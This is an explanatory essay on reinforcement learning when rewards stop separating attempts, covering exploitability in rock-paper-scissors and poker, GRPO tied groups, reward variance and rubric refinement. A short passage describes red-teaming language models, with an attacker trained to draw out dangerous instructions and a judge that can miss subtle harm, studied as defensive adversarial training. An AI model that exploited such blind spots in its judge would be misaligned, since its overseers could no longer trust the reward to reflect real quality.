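# Training against strong adversaries when the reward cannot tell good from adequate

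## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries something and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. The training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have used this method for board games, poker and robots, and they now use it to shape the behaviour of language models. It works only while different attempts earn different rewards. Once a system beats every opponent it meets, or passes every test in its training set, all its attempts earn the same reward, although the system may still be far from good. A reward is flat when it gives the same score to behaviours of different quality, which leaves the training procedure no basis for favouring the better ones.

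One remedy is to train the system, called the learner, against an adversary. The adversary is a second agent or a search procedure that earns a reward when the learner fails. Each failure it finds exposes a hidden fault and gives the learner a loss to train on. Researchers working on poker and other games developed the method, and AI developers now apply related methods to language models.

In software, adequate work can score the same as good work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes by AI agents. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, even after adjusting for their own inconsistency (they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes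 that their projects had merged). Some of the rejected work was merely untidy, but some of it broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, without feedback, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents can do. It is better evidence about the tests, because a reward built from them would give the same score to a change that a maintainer would merge and one that a maintainer would reject.

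### Policy, reward and gradient

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of a learner taking each action in each situation. Game theorists call it a strategy. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

Many training methods use gradients. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the approach as searching directly for the parameters that give the highest expected reward. The gradient is the slope of that expected reward, which shows how much the reward would change if each parameter increased slightly. It is usually impossible to compute exactly, so the procedure estimates it from experience. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the learner plays a batch of episodes,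 and the update then makes actions that led to high returns more likely and actions that led to low returns less likely.

Training changes a policy through differences in reward between its possible actions. If no small change in behaviour would alter the expected reward, the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same, whether it is good or bad. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this precise for pass-or-fail rewards. Every policy whose outputs all pass earns the maximum reward of 1, so the basic gradient algorithm does not push the policy towards any one of them over another.

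### Rock-paper-scissors with a flawed learner

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to define the remaining concepts. Two players choose a move at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses.

Suppose that a learner plays rock 1/2 of the time, paper 1/4 and scissors 1/4. Its fault is too much rock. Let the opponent play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. On average, rock then earns the learner *c* − *b*, paper earns *a* − *c*, and scissors earns *b* − *a*. Weighting these by the learner's own probabilities gives its score per round:

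1/2 (*c* − *b*) + 1/4 (*a* − *c*) + 1/4 (*b* − *a*) = 1/4 (*c* − *b*)

The learner loses to opponents that play paper more often than scissors, and to nobody else. The table sets it beside two other policies.

| Opponent | Learner (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | Always rock | Each move 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | −1/4 | −1 | 0 |
| Always scissors | +1/4 | +1 | 0 |
| Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
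| **Exploitability** | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent. The best response to this learner is to play paper every time, which wins 1/4 per round.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3 and average a score of 0. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, point out that equilibria are special in two-player zero-sum games. If the rules favour neither side, a player who plays an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

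Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* defines it as the value of the game (the average score that optimal play secures) minus the policy's score against a best response. Here the value is 0 and the learner scores −1/4 against always-paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1/4) = 1/4.

### An opponent that plays well and one that responds

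Against the equilibrium player, *a*, *b* and *c* are all equal, so every bracket in the formula is zero and the learner scores 0. Every other policy, including always-rock, also scores 0, so the reward against this unbeatable opponent is flat. Always-paper is a terrible player that loses every round to scissors, but it is the opponent against which the learner's fault loses the most points.

This happens because an equilibrium player mixes its moves in proportions that give every move in its opponent's equilibrium policy the same expected reward. A learner that plays those moves in the wrong proportions therefore does just as well on average as one that plays them in the right proportions. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because all three moves belong to the equilibrium, so wrong proportions are the only possible mistake. In more complex games a player can also choose bad actions,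 so an equilibrium player does come out ahead on average, as Brown and Sandholm note.

Even so, a strong opponent can fail to exploit many of an agent's faults. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for 100,000 episodes on Leduc poker, a two-player game with a six-card deck. A near-equilibrium opponent won 0.72 points a game from it, less than a third of the 2.4 or so that exact best responses would have won, averaged over the two seats. Best responses to a player acting at random would have won slightly less than 2.4.

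An opponent that responds to the learner gives training a difference in scores to learn from. Against always-paper, rock now earns −1, paper 0 and scissors +1, so a gradient step shifts probability from rock to scissors. If the step adds 1/8 of each move's score to that move's probability, the learner then plays rock with probability 3/8, paper 1/4 and scissors 3/8, and always-paper no longer beats it on average.

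The outcome depends on whether the opponent keeps adapting. If it continues to play paper, the learner drifts to always playing scissors, which loses to rock every time, so its exploitability rises from 1/4 to 1. If the opponent instead switches to its new best response, rock, it wins 1/8 per round. A step of 1/16 against rock then takes the learner to 3/8 rock, 5/16 paper and 5/16 scissors, and its exploitability falls to 1/16. The steps have to shrink. A first step of 1/4 would have shifted too much weight from rock to scissors and left the learner just as exploitable as before.

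*Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) proves the general result behind this arithmetic. The gradient of a policy's score against a best response, with that opponent held fixed, is also a gradient of the policy's worst-case score, in a generalised sense that allows for the kinks where the best response switches, as it did above from paper to rock. Following this gradient lowers exploitability directly, provided that the procedure finds a new best response after each change. In general, the theorem guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Guaranteeing an equilibrium requires further conditions, including that the policy is a plain table of probabilities rather than a neural network.

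An adversary needs information about the learner to respond to it. In a small game, it can count the learner's moves. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds, which makes scissors the natural reply. Counting is infeasible in a large game, but Timbers and colleagues observed that a learner with a fixed policy is part of the adversary's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the adversary to beat it. This training finds an approximate best response, so the loss it uncovers is a lower bound on the learner's loss against an exact best response.

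Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, tested 43 programs against each other and against new opponents trained to beat them. Most of the programs were entries in two competitions from around 2000. They play matches of 1,000 rounds and can react to each other's earlier moves. One program, PhasenBott, won by an average of 232 points a match across the population but lost by 112 to its most difficult opponent there. On average, a program's worst loss to another member of the population was 316 points. This rose to 420 when new opponents were trained against each program separately, as they found weaknesses that the existing programs had missed.

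A player can have low exploitability without being skilled. A player that chooses each move 1/3 of the time is unexploitable and averaged exactly 0 in the same tests, while the best program averaged 288. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that a good agent needs both a high average return and robustness to an opponent that tries to exploit it. Timbers and colleagues add that exploitability is a crude measure in games that end in a win or loss, because a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it wins.

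### From games to language models

Outside games, the corresponding method is adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model fails and training the model to do well on them. The search has to continue as the model changes, for the reason illustrated by the rock-paper-scissors learner. Training on a fixed list of old failures is like training against an opponent that always plays paper. The model can learn to handle everything on the list and still develop new faults, or keep old ones that the list doesn't cover.

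A red team is a group of people or models that searches for a system's failures before others find them. When the system is a language model, the adversary is an attacker that writes, for example, requests meant to draw out dangerous instructions. The learner is the defender, which has to refuse those requests while remaining useful. Some developers train the attacker and defender together, each against the latest version of the other.

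The comparison with games is imperfect in two ways. First, the rules of rock-paper-scissors determine who won a round, but a person or an automated judge has to decide whether a model's answer was harmful, good or only adequate, and that judge can be wrong. An adversary can exploit only the faults that the judge counts as failures. Second, nobody can compute an exact best response to a large language model. If a red team finds nothing, we can't tell from that result alone whether the defender is good or the red team searched badly.

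Two questions remain. When does an adversary that responds to the learner supply the signal that a flat reward lacks? And does the strength of that adversary limit alignment training, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, or does something else?

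## Why learning stops when the reward no longer separates attempts

Suppose a learner attempts one task many times and earns 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. Its expected reward per attempt is *p*, the probability that it passes, so the strength of the training signal depends on how much *p* changes when the learner's parameters change.

### The gradient of a pass-or-fail reward

A policy with a single parameter, θ, is enough to show this. Let the probability of passing be the logistic function of θ, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

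*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Differentiating the expected reward gives e^(−θ) / (1 + e^(−θ))², which equals *p*(1 − *p*). This gradient peaks at 0.25 when the learner passes half the time and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. At *p* = 0.98 it is 0.0196, about a thirteenth of its peak.

At *p* = 0.98, the learner can gain only 0.02 more reward on that task, so a weak gradient is not a defect in itself. It becomes a problem when passing is a poor measure of quality, or when the learner would fail on inputs that are rare in its training.

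An adversary changes the inputs. Suppose the learner has a parameter θ and passes an input of difficulty *d* with probability equal to the logistic function of θ − *d*. With θ = 3.89, it passes ordinary inputs (*d* = 0) 98% of the time. If an adversary finds an input with *d* = 3.89, the pass rate there is 50%, and the gradient of the pass rate with respect to θ is 0.25. Adding that gradient to θ cuts the failure rate on ordinary inputs from 2% to about 1.6%, whereas adding the gradient from an ordinary input would cut it only to 1.96%.

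The hard input helps with the easy one here because both depend on the same parameter. A neural network has billions of parameters, and what it learns from an adversary's inputs may or may not carry over to other inputs.

### Groups of attempts that score alike

In practice the training procedure doesn't know *p* and has to estimate the gradient from samples. A common method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and each answer receives an advantage:

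advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If seven answers out of eight pass, each passing answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the failing one has −2.65. If four pass and four fail, the advantages are +1 and −1.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, and the advantage is usually set to zero. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that the reward then contributes nothing to the gradient. Many versions of GRPO also include a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards a reference copy of itself. In a tied group, only this penalty contributes to the gradient.

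If the attempts are independent, a group of eight ties with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Success rate *p* | Gradient *p*(1 − *p*) | Groups of 8 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 66% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 85% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

An adversary that lowers the success rate from 0.98 to 0.5 therefore cuts the share of wasted groups from 85% to less than 1%. The formula is symmetrical, so lowering the success rate to 0.02 would leave the share at 85% (adversaries that always win are discussed later).

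*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the GRPO update points from the failing answers towards the passing ones, and its size is proportional to the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.33 with one failure in eight and 0.50 with an even split, so a group with one failure produces an update two-thirds as large as a group with four. Most of the reduction in update size at *p* = 0.98 therefore comes from groups with no failures. Averaged over all groups of eight, the formula gives the one-parameter policy an update of about 0.05 at *p* = 0.98 and 0.46 at *p* = 0.5.

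Ties are common on real problems. Bay and Yearick used the recorded success rates of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 215,608 mathematics problems. At those rates, 44% of groups of eight attempts would give no signal, as would 17% of groups of 64. About 11% of the problems would give no signal at any group size, because the model had solved them either every time or never. These figures describe a fixed model, not a training run. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four during a training run on school mathematics problems, and 69% of them tied. In most of those ties, every answer was wrong, so the tasks were more often too hard for the model than too easy.

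### Easy tests and judges that miss the difference

A reward can stop separating attempts for two reasons, which need different fixes. Sometimes the tests are too easy. Two sorting programs may both pass a test suite although one of them crashes on an empty list, and adding an empty list to the suite would separate them. In other cases, the judge gives two answers the same score even though the answers it sees differ in quality. If one essay cites a real study and another cites an invented one, a judge who never looks up citations will rate them equally, whatever the topic.

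Some of the code changes that METR asked maintainers to review broke other code, a problem that more tests could have caught. Others worked but were too untidy to merge, which no test of behaviour would catch.

An adversary directly fixes the problem of easy tests by finding harder inputs. Harder inputs don't help if the judge would also miss the fault in the answers to them. Worse, the adversary's own reward usually comes from the same judge. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender with group-normalised advantages like those above. A language model scores how far the defender's answer fulfils a harmful request, from 0 to 1. The attacker earns that score, and on harmful requests the defender earns 1 minus it. If this judge gave 0 both to a safe answer and to a subtly harmful one, the defender's reward would not favour the safe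 answer, and the attacker would earn nothing extra for eliciting the harmful one.

An adversary can still help if it makes the fault visible to the judge, for example by showing that the essay's source does not exist. Critics and debaters, discussed in a later section, have this role.

When a group of answers gets nearly equal scores, developers can try to work out whether the answers are alike or the reward is failing to separate them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a judge model to apply. The system measures how much the answers in such a group differ in wording and meaning. If they are nearly identical, it leaves the group out of training. If they vary, it attributes the equal scores to the rubric and saves the case for training a better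 rubric writer. The test is approximate, since two answers can differ a great deal and be equally good. The full system averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, against 70.8 when the policy also trained on the uninformative groups.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Learning can slow down even when scores are not exactly tied. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score answers. Developers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. Razin and colleagues argue that its reward variance also matters. This variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the current policy, and it is low when the answers the policy tends to write score about the same. For a pass-or-fail reward it equals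 *p*(1 − *p*), so the earlier result is a special case.

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward across the model's answers, raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The bound also applies to raising the true quality of the answers. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while an almost entirely inaccurate one can raise true quality quickly if it scores a single very good answer far above everything else.

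Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models rescaled to a common range. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement and defined true quality. Five of the six training reward models were trained on different mixtures of data. Their accuracy on Pythia's own answers ranged from 59% to 66%, and the variance of their scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers made the sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11.

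The perfectly accurate reward model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to demonstrate this effect. Still, one of the imperfect models also beat ArmoRM over the first couple of passes. That lead is temporary, because with longer training true quality levels off sooner under an imperfect reward and may fall.

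High reward variance alone does not ensure that training improves true quality. In a second experiment, with four publicly available reward models, the one with the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in true quality. An adversary or a new rubric can likewise spread scores out without making them a better guide to quality.

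### Telling excellent answers from great ones

Reward errors do the most damage when they affect the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the penalty's strength. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 gains about 22,000 times as much weight as one that scores 0, so training concentrates on whatever the reward ranks highest. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward can misjudge most answers and still give nearly ideal results if it orders the best 10% correctly. If the reward reverses the order at the top, results look acceptable early in training and then collapse.

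One test used rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written from the prompt alone. On 1,000 prompts, it measured how often the rubric score agreed with GPT-4.1's direct choice between two answers, counting ties as errors. They agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The rubrics could separate poor answers from decent ones but often failed to rank two good ones.

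To improve the rubrics, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two top-scoring answers, asked what distinguished them, and turned the reply into new or sharper criteria. In one medical case, two strong answers had tied until the rubric required them to say that urgent imaging was necessary to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did. Four comparisons between strong answers raised agreement on the good pairs to 49.2%.

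The gains carried over to training. A model trained on the original health rubrics beat a fixed opponent, Qwen3-8B, in 21.7% of comparisons. Refining the rubrics with one comparison between two mediocre answers raised this to 22.4%. Using four comparisons between strong answers raised it to 31.4%, and drawing those answers from a more varied set of models raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these contests. This was a deliberate choice that removes disagreement between judges, but it leaves open whether anyone else would prefer the results. The score also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a more independent check because its rubrics come from human experts.

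No adversary took part, since nothing earned a reward for making the learner fail. The method cured a flat reward by improving the judge.

### Remedies that need no adversary

The simplest response to tied groups is to discard them. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Adding this step, the last of several changes, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%.

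The number of attempts needed to get both a pass and a failure on a prompt rises steeply as the learner improves. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the average as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, where *p* is the probability that an attempt passes. That is 3 attempts at *p* = 0.5 and 50 at *p* = 0.98. The benefit of discarding tied groups is also uncertain. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75, and discarding tied groups hindered progress after that. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding them confines training to problems of medium difficulty, and proposes giving hard prompts more attempts instead.

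Another option is to stop comparing answers with their group. Nie and colleagues gave every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, so tied groups still produced an update. With groups of four, this raised a model's score on a test of school mathematics from 25.5% to 73.8%, while the group-relative method reached only 28.4%. Groups of eight closed most of the gap, with 85.8% for fixed advantages and 81.7% for the group-relative method. Fixed advantages are useful when most ties are failures, as they were in that run. When every answer passes, however, they reward adequate answers as much as good ones.

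One remedy is to give the judge a finer rubric. *RuACT* (2026) counted how often the criteria in a medical rubric stopped separating a model's answers during training. In 36% of cases every answer in the group met the criterion, and in another 25% none did. Where every answer had passed, a separate judge with a finer scale found some difference in quality in 71% of the groups it checked. Splitting such criteria into narrower ones raised the average contrast between fresh answers from 0.053 to 0.365. The reward's agreement with an independent judge improved much less, from 57.7% to 60.8%, and it fell to 53.6% in a control with shuffled sub-criteria. Compared with ordinary GRPO, splitting criteria raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.8 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 1.9 points for one with 1.7 billion.

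Much of the new contrast may therefore have had little to do with quality. One cause, according to *RAR^2* (2026), is that a judge model can give different verdicts on the same answer. The paper proposes collecting several verdicts and dropping the criteria on which they are unreliable. Rubrics also tend to list more of what an answer should contain than of what it should leave out. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), training on a standard rubric reward raised the share of wanted content by 15 percentage points but slightly worsened performance on the criteria against unwanted content.

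If the tests are too easy, developers can choose harder tasks. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a system that predicts each prompt's success rate before sampling and keeps those with intermediate rates, which avoids generating answers that would be discarded. But this requires suitable problems, and there may be few left for a strong model.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) made easy problems hard again. They took 2,147 mathematics questions that a small model answered correctly in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each question, they kept the opening of one failed attempt, cut at the point from which the model would still reach the correct answer about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. The model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, tested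 without such openings, rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same questions in their original form gave 40.7%, and training on the same number of new questions of medium difficulty gave 44.0%.

This is the clearest evidence here that lowering *p* to 0.5 restores learning, and that what the model learns carries over to ordinary inputs. As in adversarial training, progress also levelled off on a fixed set of failures and resumed when the researchers collected new ones from the improved model. The method still needs ordinary sampling to produce a failure first, so the researchers had to leave out another 2,455 questions, about a third of the training set, that the model had answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Finding any remaining faults on those questions will require searching for them.

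## How poker researchers measured the distance from optimal play

By 2010, tournament scores barely distinguished the best poker programs. Nobody knew how much each would lose to an opponent built to beat it. Researchers set out to compute that opponent's strategy, exactly when the game was small enough and approximately otherwise.

### Walking the game tree

A game tree has a branch for every card that might appear and every action a player might take. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so many points on the tree look identical to them, and a best response must use the same action at every point in such a group. Calculating that action means weighting each point by its reach probability, the chance that the deal and the opponent's policy lead there.

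A three-card game illustrates the calculation. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a jack, a queen or a king. The opponent acts first and may bet one more chip. If the opponent bets, the responder either calls by matching the bet or folds and gives up the pot. If there is no bet or the responder calls, the higher card wins. Suppose the opponent always bets with the king, never bets with the queen, and bluffs with the jack half the time.

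Say the responder holds the queen and faces a bet. The opponent had an equal chance of receiving the king or the jack, so the reach probabilities are 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for the king and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the jack. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, while folding loses one chip either way:

call: 1/2 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −1/2

fold: (1/2 + 1/4) × (−1) = −3/4

The best response therefore calls. In the remaining quarter of cases, the opponent has the jack and doesn't bet, so the queen wins one chip, for a total value of −1/4. The same method gives +5/4 for the king and −1 for the jack, so the responder averages exactly 0. An optimal opponent would bluff only a third of the time and win 1/18 of a chip per game, so this opponent's exploitability is 1/18.

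The procedure is the same in larger games. It carries the reach probabilities down the tree and multiplies them by the payoffs at the end of each game. On the way back up, it takes the highest value wherever the responder acts and adds the values wherever the opponent or the dealer acts. One pass gives both the best response and its winnings.

### An exact answer in about a day

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones, and the rules fix the size of every bet. The game has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. A computer that examined three billion of them per second would need ten years to go through them all once.

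In 2011, Johanson and colleagues found the exact answer in just over a day by combining four improvements. The largest speedup came from following only public events, meaning the bets and the shared cards. The opponent doesn't know the responder's cards, so the opponent's reach probabilities are the same whichever hand the responder holds. The ordinary procedure looks up these probabilities again for each of up to 1,326 hands. The researchers estimate that looking them up once and evaluating all the hands together made the calculation about 110 times faster.

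They also sped up the comparison of hands at the end of a game. Checking each of the responder's hands against each of the opponent's takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of hands. If the hands are sorted by strength, the calculation can move up the list and keep running totals of the probability that the opponent holds something weaker, equal or stronger. The two players can't hold the same card, so it subtracts the probabilities of opposing hands that contain either of the responder's cards. It then adds back the probability of the hand that contains both, which it subtracted twice. This method gives the same result 7.7 times faster.

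Until more cards appear, a two of hearts is worth as much as a two of spades, so the procedure can also evaluate one deal from each equivalent set and multiply the result by the number of deals in the set. This makes the game tree 21.5 times smaller, provided that the program being tested treats equivalent deals alike.

Finally, the researchers divided the work into the 24,570 parts that the tree splits into after the first round of betting, which have no calculations in common. Each part takes about 4.5 minutes, so one processor would need 76 days to finish them all, but 72 processors can share the work.

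### What the 2010 competition programs could lose

Poker researchers measure winnings in milliblinds, or thousandths of a big blind. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards, and the small blind is half as large. A player who folds every hand loses the average of the two, or 750 milliblinds per game. Professionals aim to win at least 50 milliblinds per game.

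Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the cooperation of the programs' developers. The middle column gives each program's average result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
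| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |
| *Always folding* | – | 750 |

The two Hyperborean programs scored within three milliblinds of Rockhopper, but a best response would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from either of them. Even the least exploitable program could lose 135 milliblinds, well above what a professional aims to win. Johanson and colleagues doubted that an adversary could win that much in practice without knowing the program's full policy in advance.

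PULPO was the second most exploitable of the seven, but it won the competition's bankroll event, which rewarded total winnings against all the entrants. Its developers had accepted higher exploitability in return for larger winnings from weak opponents. Low exploitability limits how much a player can lose to any opponent, but it doesn't necessarily maximize winnings against a particular group of entrants.

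A program that adapts during play may be able to exploit weak opponents without becoming easy to exploit itself. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent against a varied pool of flawed opponents and let it consider previous hands. It learned to exploit weak opponents, including kinds absent from its training, and did no worse than before against equilibrium players. The equilibrium result is only weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit, because an equilibrium player does not take advantage of many mistakes. *StratFormer* (2026) points out that a best response to a mistaken model of the opponent can itself be highly exploitable.

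The exact measure also exposed a fault in how developers built these programs. Hold'em was too large to solve directly, so they solved an abstraction, a smaller game that grouped similar hands together, and used the solution in the real game. When Johanson and colleagues measured exploitability during the solving process, it kept falling in the abstraction, but in real hold'em it fell quickly and then rose slowly and steadily, a form of overfitting. Larger abstractions did give less exploitable programs. Researchers had been unable to assume this because experiments with a toy game had produced counterexamples.

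### Local best response in no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have left. This raises the number of decision points from about 10¹⁴ to more than 10¹⁶⁰, too many for an exact calculation. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed an approximation called local best response, which looks only one action ahead.

Local best response plays ordinary hands against the program under test. It can't see the program's cards, but it can query the program's policy. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, local best response multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would have taken that action with that pair, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the program raises with aces far more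 often than with sevens, a raise makes aces more likely relative to sevens.

To choose its own action, local best response assumes that nobody will bet again after it. Suppose that the pot holds 100 chips and it can either check, which means adding nothing, or bet 100. If it checks, it has a 31% chance of winning, so checking is worth 31 chips. If it bets, the program will fold 70% of the time, and local best response will beat the hands that call only 10% of the time. The bet is worth

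0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 100) = 49

so local best response bets. As with any approximate best response, its average winnings over many hands are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

Lisý and Bowling applied local best response to Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 competition, and to two earlier University of Alberta programs. The 2016 winner's developers could not take part before the paper's deadline. Every match among the top three programs of 2016 had been decided by less than 24 milliblinds per hand, but local best response won more than 3,000 milliblinds per hand from each of the four programs, over four times what they would have lost by always folding.

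Most of this loss came from grouping hands together. Local best response won 4,789 per hand against the 2014 Alberta program using only the bet sizes that the program had prepared for, and it did no better with a wider choice of bets, winning 4,675. Act1's largest loss to local best response was 3,302, compared with 4,020 for Slumbot, although Slumbot had finished ahead of Act1 in the competition. Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't prove that Act1 is less exploitable.

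### How a weak adversary misleads

The results depended heavily on which bets local best response could make and when. The table gives its winnings in milliblinds per hand. When it bet only in the last two of the four rounds, it checked or called in the first two.

| Options for local best response | Alberta 2013 | Alberta 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
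| Also bet the pot or everything, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Full Cards was a large experimental program that distinguished every hand but prepared for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. It played with half the usual number of chips. Local best response lost 536 per hand against it when limited to the same four actions. On its own, this result might have suggested that the program had no serious weakness.

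Lisý and Bowling could check this by computing a full best response, because the game with only those four actions was small enough. That adversary won 90 per hand. Both adversaries faced the same program with the same bets, so the difference of 626 between them came entirely from the quality of their search.

With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403. Full Cards had no strategy for most of these bets and had to treat each as one of the sizes in its strategy. Local best response still won 1,849 when it could only fold, call or choose from five bet sizes, most of which were also missing from Full Cards' strategy. A full best response limited to the original actions could not have found this fault.

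More options can also make an imperfect adversary worse. Against Slumbot, local best response won 3,763 when it waited until the last two rounds to bet, but only 763 when it could bet from the start. It looks only one action ahead, so when it can bet early, it takes small profits by making Slumbot fold before the pot has grown. Betting early also hurt it against a player that always calls. The best response to that player is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything with any hand more likely to win than lose, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet everything as soon as it was the favourite, and 49 when it had to wait for the last two rounds.

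These results make it harder to interpret a test that finds no weakness. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) described a no-limit poker program that recomputes its policy at each decision instead of solving an abstraction of the whole game in advance. DeepStack won an average of 492 milliblinds per game from 33 professional players over 44,852 games. Local best response lost more than 350 milliblinds per game to DeepStack under every setting tested. The setting that had won 2,403 from Full Cards lost 775 to DeepStack.

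DeepStack therefore lacked the weaknesses that local best response had found in earlier programs. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search. Their caution is reasonable, because an adversary that looked one step ahead found no weakness in Full Cards, even though it lost 90 to a full best response.

### Learned best responses

Local best response relies on an assumption specific to poker, that nobody will bet again. Timbers and colleagues replaced this assumption with a neural network that estimates how each position will turn out. Their adversary uses the network while searching several moves ahead and sampling the cards that the opponent might hold. The network learns from games against the fixed opponent, so the method works in almost any two-player zero-sum game.

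The researchers compared the learned adversary with local best response on simple Texas hold'em players whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player that acts at random, the learned adversary won 99% of what a true best response would win, while local best response won 65%. Against a player that always calls, the learned adversary won only 69%. Local best response won 99% because its assumption about future betting was exactly right for that player.

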